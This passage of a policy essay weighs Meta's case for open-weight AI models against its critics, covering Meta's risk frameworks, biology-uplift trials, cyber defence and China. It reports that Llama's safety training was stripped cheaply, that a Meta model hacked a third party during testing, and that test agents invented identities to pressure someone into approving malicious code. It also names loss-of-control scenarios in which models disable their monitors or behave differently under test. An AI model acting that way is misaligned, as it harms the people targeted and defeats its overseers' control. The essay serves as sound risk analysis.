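This is a large concession. A company can send a software fix to millions of machines within hours, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and injected, and a stronger AI speeds up only some of those steps. Leaving knowledge out of training is at least a safeguard that a user cannot simply switch off, though Patel had already pointed out that somebody could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning.

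Patel also asked about a model that lied to its developers during training. Zuckerberg said he mostly saw hallucination at present, in which a model states falsehoods without any apparent purpose, and that he worried more about people using AI to spread misinformation. Governments that interfere in elections change their methods each time Meta blocks one, and Meta's defence was to improve its own AI systems faster than they improved theirs. He called this an arms race and thought Meta was winning. He was optimistic that Meta would be able to publish new models "for the foreseeable future".

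### The July 2024 essay, step by step

Three months later, in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", Zuckerberg turned these replies into an ordered argument, which began by dividing harm into two kinds. Harm is unintentional when nobody running the system wants it, as when a model gives bad medical advice or, in more futuristic scenarios, copies itself. It is intentional when somebody uses a model to do damage.

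Zuckerberg thought that most of people's worries about AI, including most of the catastrophic ones, were about unintentional harm, and that open models were safer in this respect because anyone could examine them. This is true only if outsiders can find faults in a model roughly as they can in a program. They can test a model freely once they have it, but nobody can read its weights as a programmer reads code. People who run their own copies also have to install improved versions themselves.

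Zuckerberg argued that because models learn from information already on the internet, the risk of intentional harm should be judged by whether a model helps someone do more harm than they could with what a search engine quickly finds. This difference is known as marginal risk. The comparison is fair, but it yields a low estimate only if a model mostly retrieves facts. Patel's example involved diagnosis, which a search engine does not do, and Zuckerberg himself wrote that individuals might one day use AI to create entirely new harms.

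Zuckerberg argued that safety would depend on a balance of power. If everyone has models of a similar generation, he said, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep criminals in check. He again cited Meta's social networks, where the company's large AI systems catch people who use smaller ones.

Most of the argument depends on this step, which requires three things to be true. Extra computing power must provide protection, which Zuckerberg had declined to claim for biological weapons. The large institutions must be well-intentioned and deploy the defences. And openness must help them more than it helps their attackers. If models were closed and their makers screened customers well, a hospital could have a strong model while the gang attacking it had none. Publishing the weights makes the model available to both. Zuckerberg therefore needs to show either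 that attackers would get comparable models anyway, or that closed models would leave many defenders without good ones.

Zuckerberg treated China separately from small actors because it has a state's vast resources. He thought that closing American models, as some people wanted, would fail to keep them from China because America's adversaries are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are badly placed to prevent theft. He expected closed models to leave the best AI with a few big companies and foreign adversaries, while American start-ups and universities went without. He preferred an open ecosystem in which leading companies worked closely with the US government and its allies to help them be first to make the most of each advance.

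The argument about theft holds only if companies cannot secure their models even when they try, and a stolen copy is worth nearly as much to China as a published one. The second condition is doubtful because a spy agency has to steal each new model and then decide whom to trust with it, whereas every Chinese company can download a published model on the day it comes out. The claim that closing models disadvantages America also assumes that American developers could not make do with paid access to closed models.

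The essay mentions testing before release but, unlike both 2023 statements and the Patel interview, does not say that Meta might withhold a model. An essay promoting a new model is an unlikely place to discuss withholding the next one, so the omission is not a retraction. But in May 2024, two months before the essay, Meta and other companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, which required Meta to publish thresholds of the kind Patel had asked about.

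### What Meta wrote down

Meta (2025) published its thresholds on 3 February 2025 in the *Frontier AI Framework*. The document lists catastrophic outcomes in two areas, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and describes "threat scenarios", steps essential to causing those outcomes. In one scenario, a small group with low or moderate skill becomes able to carry out complex laboratory work. Meta rates a model by how much it would help someone carry out a threat scenario.

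Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced it on 8 April 2026, the day Muse Spark came out. Meta said the new standards applied to its most advanced models, whether open or closed.

| Rating | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant help with a threat scenario: release | Could not substantially contribute to one: deploy |
| High | Significant help: do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deployment could substantially contribute: deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
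| Critical | Would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: stop development | Further development could substantially contribute, or deployment could uniquely enable a scenario with no way to mitigate it: continue only if the risk is acceptable |

Meta's 2025 framework answered much of Patel's question. Meta would rate a model at least high risk, and not release it, if it significantly helped a small group grow smallpox. But the framework measured that help by comparing people who had the new model with people who had textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. This added AI models to the baseline in the essay's search-engine test. If a rival had already published a model that could coach a bioterrorist, Meta's equally capable model would add little and could pass. Every company could reason the same way, and each release would raise the baseline.

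The critical rating had a similar weakness. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained that it was unclear how to interpret "uniquely". An appendix does define the term to mean that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. That definition is clear but very demanding, because two equally dangerous models from different companies could each escape the rating. The Center also found it strange that the framework dealt only with misuse and ignored what AI agents might do by themselves. Zuckerberg had told Fridman that autonomy was what needed to be governed.

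The 2026 version fixed some of this. Its test is whether an outcome would be possible without general-purpose AI, so a rival's dangerous model no longer counts as part of the baseline. It also adds loss of control, with scenarios in which a model disables the systems that monitor it or behaves differently when it detects a test. These are close to the deception Patel had asked about. Both versions allow release once the risk is down to moderate, so the change from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" is smaller than it sounds. The critical rating did become softer, because the plain instruction to stop development is gone.

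Neither the 2025 framework nor the 2026 one fully solves the problem of removable safeguards. The 2025 framework listed fine-tuning, filters, blocking certain countries and releasing in stages as examples of mitigation. Of these, only releasing in stages still helps once people hold the weights, because it gives others time to prepare. The 2026 framework rates a model before Meta adds safeguards. For an open release, this is more informative than a rating with safeguards in place, because it is closer to what a determined user will end up with. The 2026 framework also calls for an updated safety report when a closed model becomes open, as Muse Spark 1.2 did in October 2026.

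### Superintelligence in sight

The condition Zuckerberg had stated in 2023 for reconsidering open releases was met between the two frameworks. In Meta's July 2025 memo, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that AI systems had begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight" and would raise "novel safety concerns". He reconsidered open releases in the memo, as he had promised the senators, and signalled more caution about them, but he did not say which models Meta would hold back.

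By August 2026, Zuckerberg had drawn nearly the opposite lesson. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he called a balance of power the foundation of safety and argued that spreading superintelligence became more urgent as it approached. He argued that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would win cases they deserved to lose, but that courts would be fairer than they are now if everybody had one. Similarly, he wrote that one person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but that giving everybody those skills would make all systems more secure. He thought the most dangerous course was for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

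He was still cautious about biology. He wrote that there were few precedents to show how likely an attack was, and that people had been able to make harmful compounds for decades but had rarely done so. He proposed controlling physical materials and developing cures faster, roughly as Patel had suggested to him. He added that if harmful cases appeared, "we should adjust our strategy". That is reasonable for a closed model, which its maker can change, but with published weights the adjustment would apply only to the next release.

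Two other passages weaken the argument of 2024. Defenders would now need more than extra computing power. In some cases they would also have more advanced models, and laboratories would give the government early versions before training had finished. Zuckerberg also feared that a self-improving AI could become so efficient that it outweighed everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computers. If so, owning the most computers would not guarantee an advantage. He proposed that several laboratories reach this stage at about the same time and that people direct most of the world's computing power.

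His view of autonomy had changed even more. In 2023 he had wanted rules for autonomy in place before anyone gave AI systems goals. He now wrote that letting an AI system direct its own goals was "not inherently harmful by itself", as long as the balance of power favoured people.

The argument also no longer depended on open weights. Zuckerberg wanted everyone to have a personal AI agent, and Meta can provide one from its own servers without publishing any weights. He still supported open models as a protection against centralisation, but promised only that "some" models would be open. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that when Meta kept Muse Wonder closed, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, spoke of security and performance.

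The April framework had left the decision to release a model to Meta's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk. In the August essay, Zuckerberg also wrote that no one, including him, should make that decision alone, and that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria and review whether each release met them. This is a firmer check than his assurance to Patel that Meta would act responsibly, but it is not fully independent, because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect the directors.

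## What safety critics answered, and what the evidence shows

Many of the critics who answered Zuckerberg in 2024 could accept Llama 3.1 but objected to Meta publishing one stronger model after another without saying where it would stop.

Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook with Zuckerberg and later became one of the biggest funders of AI safety work, told Goldman that he did not oppose open models in general. But he said, "I don't think it's appropriate to keep releasing ever more powerful versions." Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) took much the same view in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, a review in his AI newsletter. He was more than 99% confident that Llama 3.1 was safe enough, and he expected the release to do more good than harm unless one cared a great deal about America's lead over its rivals. But he thought that if Meta kept going, it would eventually publish a model capable of catastrophe,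 and that its tests would quite possibly fail to detect the danger before the weights were public.

### Why the critics wanted a limit

Mowshowitz's argument needs only three premises: models keep improving, tests are imperfect and publication is permanent. Even companies that publish weights accept the third. Staff of Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models, co-wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which states that a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The paper concludes that a developer should set a lower danger threshold for an open model than for a closed one, because it cannot watch how people use the open model or cut them off. Meta's 2026 framework has one set of ratings for open and closed models.

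Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote in July 2024 that his group could strip the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in minutes, for 50 cents. He had predicted a wave of personalised spam when the first LLaMA leaked, but most of the attacks he knew of had used GPT-4, because attackers prefer the best model available. He thought Llama 3.1 might be the first open model they would choose instead. He pointed out that OpenAI could shut down a malicious version of its model, while Meta could not do the same with Llama.

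Joshua Saxe of Meta replied that the company had published its security tests and improved the filters it offered with the model. Those filters help a business that wants a well-behaved chatbot, but an attacker can leave them off. Mowshowitz therefore gave little weight to Meta's finding that Llama 3.1 offered insignificant help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, unless the testers had used a version without safeguards. Meta adopted this approach in April 2026, when it began rating models before adding safeguards.

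Mowshowitz also had a good answer to the comparison with Linux. Someone who runs Linux wants its security holes closed because they endanger that person first. A fraudster who runs Llama may prefer the model with its faults. Public scrutiny therefore improves safety only among users who want a safe model. Tse and colleagues warn that even these users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

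He was less fair in writing that Zuckerberg's essay did not even mention catastrophic risk. The essay did mention it, but offered little more than transparency and outside scrutiny as a remedy for unintended harm.

Researchers have made some progress on safeguards that last. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites evidence that filtering harmful topics out of the training data prevents misuse more robustly. Zuckerberg had suggested a similar approach when he spoke to Patel. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes methods that help a model resist learning harmful behaviour from a few examples. But the November update rates the protections as immature and notes that people have fine-tuned many open models specifically for harmful tasks.

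### The exchange between Harris and Zuckerberg

The argument had already come up in person at Senator Schumer's forum in September 2023. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said that his team had removed Llama 2's safeguards in a few hours for $800, and that the altered model then gave instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. The session was closed to most of the press, and this account comes from two unnamed people who spoke to The Washington Post, whose report the Press Herald reprinted. Meta declined to comment.

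Harris and Zuckerberg could both have been right. Harris had shown that the safeguards could be removed, but not that the answers were correct or that a beginner could have used them. Even if the facts were already online, as Zuckerberg said, a model's advice might still add something. Two research teams have since tested this by giving one group of people the internet and another group the internet plus a model, then comparing what they managed to do.

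### Is a search engine the right baseline?

Zuckerberg's retort to Harris was an appeal to marginal risk. The fullest account of that idea is by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. One of the 25 authors was Joelle Pineau of Meta. They proposed that anyone who claims open models are dangerous should work through six steps:

1. name the threat and who would carry it out;
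2. establish how much of this harm happens already;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. give evidence that open models add to the harm;
5. consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

The 2024 paper "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reviewed seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found six of them incomplete. It noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but the six leave it uncertain whether open models add risk.

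The framework can also support the case against openness. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable added risk from open image generators, which people had adapted to make fake sexual images of particular individuals. Photoshop had made such fakes possible for years, but using a ready-made model takes far less skill, and the model can run on a phone. This shows that an open model can cause substantial harm that older tools did not, though it is not evidence against Llama itself, which was mainly a text model.

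The framework also allows an open model to be compared with the same model behind a paid interface, instead of with a search engine. That comparison is closer to the choice Meta actually faced. It is less favorable to Zuckerberg's case in principle, because a closed model's maker can monitor its users, but one of the two experiments suggests that monitoring may not achieve much in practice.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger trial. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions working alone on tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only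 the internet.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

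This result supports Zuckerberg's answer to Harris, at least for beginners and the models of that time. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to succeed. At the rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and broke the work into separate tasks, so they did not test whether anyone could organise such a project alone.

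The trial cannot show how much a model from late 2026 would help. Some of the participants' difficulties came from model errors, such as wrong genetic sequences, and newer models make fewer errors. People are also getting better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They also did not test trained biologists, who can tell good advice from bad.

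The trial used closed models, but its results are probably still relevant to open ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts OpenAI's August 2025 tests of its own open model, gpt-oss-120b. On questions about practical laboratory problems, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

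The other experiment had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The study had only 57 participants and did not assign them fully at random, but the effect was large.

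Together, the two studies suggest that a search engine is the wrong baseline for judging a model's advice, but was a reasonable one for judging its help with practical work as of mid-2025. Beginners could already learn much more from a model than from the web, but their lack of manual skill held them back. Zuckerberg's claim that the information is online therefore didn't address Patel's concern that a model could help someone with a failed experiment. A larger trial that used current open models with their safeguards removed and included people with some training would come closest to settling the question.

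Zhang and colleagues also found that nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models, most of which were closed and had their safeguards on. This supports Zuckerberg's case, because if people can get around the safeguards on closed models that easily, opening the models adds less risk than the critics suppose. However, a company can strengthen the safeguards on a closed model, and several have tried to.

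*Beyond the Binary (2026)* notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, and warns against taking this as evidence of safety. That warning goes a little too far. Several years without a catastrophe are some evidence that the models people have been using are safe, but much weaker evidence about the next model, which is what the critics fear.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

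Cybersecurity was Zuckerberg's favourite example, and in early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues broadly agreed with him. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws. They knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model for this, and free tools for finding flaws had existed for years. Defenders could run the same models, and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. But Kapoor and colleagues said they were assuming that defenders would keep the better tools and invest in using them.

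AI models have already shown this capability. On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organisation during testing, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. The next day, Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, that Irregular, a firm Meta had hired to test the model's hacking abilities, had made a configuration mistake that gave the model internet access. The model then exploited a security flaw in another company's service. Ortutay names neither the model nor the company it hacked. Meta promised a report once it had finished investigating. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents in the preceding weeks.

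This was an accident, and the Associated Press did not report any link to published weights. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, cited the incidents in his reply to Zuckerberg's August essay and asked how Meta expected to control something far more capable than people (Chan and Ortutay (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). He wanted governments to pause advanced AI altogether, an argument that applies to closed models as much as open ones.

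A disclosure by Britain's AI Security Institute in the same week is more relevant to open weights. Agents the institute was testing had acted against real people and organisations, and one had invented online identities to pressure someone into approving malicious code. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It said that it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the makers' filters, and that the public does not get the models in this state (Ortutay). Anyone can create the same conditions at home with an open model, and there may be nobody watching who wants to stop the agent.

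Tse and colleagues point out that open weights do help defenders, who can adapt a model, run it on their own machines to look for flaws or respond to an attack, and depend less on a few suppliers. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best day", still thought he was right that open models are important. Lane argued that people need shared access to them for protection, now that attackers can use AI to hack into voting and benefits systems (Chan and Ortutay).

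But after finding a flaw, a defender still has to write a fix and get everyone who runs the software to install it, while an attacker can use the flaw immediately. Faster discovery favours defenders only if fixing speeds up as well. Mowshowitz made a related point about Zuckerberg's other example, the policing of Facebook. Meta does fairly well there because its tools are much better than the spammers', and publishing its best models would reduce that advantage.

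A company could help by giving a model first to the people who maintain important software, so that they can fix some flaws before attackers get the same model. A delay like Meta's ten weeks with Muse Spark 1.2 could serve this purpose, though Meta's reasons seem to have been mainly commercial. The best test of Zuckerberg's view would be to track the flaws that AI finds and record how many get fixed, how long the fixes take, and how many of the flaws are exploited in the meantime. If the backlog of unfixed flaws grows with each generation of models, he is wrong about software too.

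Zuckerberg's case is much weaker in biology, because nobody can distribute a vaccine as fast as a software fix. Open models may speed up work on vaccines and treatments, but Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the strongest defences may come at stages after an attacker has obtained information. Zuckerberg's own 2026 proposal to control physical materials is one such defence. These controls may well work, but they would work equally well with closed models, so they don't support publishing weights. To argue for that, he would need evidence that open models do more to speed up the detection and treatment of outbreaks than to help attackers.

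### Does openness help America against China?

Zuckerberg thought China would steal closed models anyway. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied that a company can protect weights more easily than code or ideas. The files run to hundreds of gigabytes, so the company has a good chance of noticing when somebody copies them. Mowshowitz added that if secrets were impossible to keep, it would be sensible to prepare to stop anyone from building dangerous models, since criminals would get those too.

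As Goldman noted, Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama. Meta told Reuters that any such use was unauthorised and broke its policy. Meta's statement was true, but the case illustrates the critics' point that a policy does not stop someone who already has the weights from misusing them. The case is weaker evidence that Llama gave China a military advantage, because the version was old and Chinese companies had their own models.

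China has since made striking progress in open models. In November 2024 Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI told Goldman that more than 90% of the open models in use were based on Llama. A year later Chinese models accounted for much of the growth on OpenRouter, and by October 2026 Meta claimed only to have the most capable *American* open model.

American companies may have given their Chinese rivals a free start, or those rivals might have caught up regardless, in which case Meta's mistake was to fall behind and then stop publishing. Keeping models closed did not fully protect them, since Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of distilling American ones, and the Trump administration has promised to crack down on the practice. Zuckerberg defended distillation in his August essay, arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe" (Chan and Ortutay). Deciding which reading is right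 would require knowing how much of Chinese developers' progress came from Llama's weights, from distillation and from their own research.

The evidence counts against Zuckerberg's stronger claim, that openness would help keep America ahead. Where American companies still lead, they do so mostly with closed models. Mowshowitz had remarked that nobody maintains Linux to give America the lead in operating systems. Zuckerberg's narrower 2023 warning, that another country might set the standard for open models, has held up better, although he was referring to Abu Dhabi.

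### The Commerce Department's middle position

A week after Llama 3.1 came out, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024) published a report on open weights that Biden had ordered the previous autumn. The agency found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions at that point, but also not enough evidence to rule out restrictions permanently. A ban would also have kept researchers from gathering the missing evidence.

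NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models and decide in advance what would make it act. For each risk, officials would choose indicators, set a threshold for each one and list possible responses. The responses ranged from controls on physical materials to allowing the public to use a model only on its maker's servers. Model size would not be enough as the only indicator. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was too small to meet the definition in Biden's order, yet it scored higher on several tests than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which met it.

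Closed models would serve as an early warning of new abilities. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between when an ability appears in a leading closed model and when it appears in an open one. The government has to act within that time, because it may be impossible to remove the ability from circulation afterwards.

This is a better policy than either publishing everything or banning open models, and it would have given Moskovitz and Mowshowitz the limit they wanted. But it needs a government able to carry it out, and NTIA admitted that the United States could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks. There is also little time to act, because by November 2025 open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that British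 and American officials regard restricting publication as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that there is still no clear procedure for deciding when to use it. NTIA had also warned that restrictions would depend heavily on agreement with other countries. An American limit would not stop DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.AI from publishing new models.
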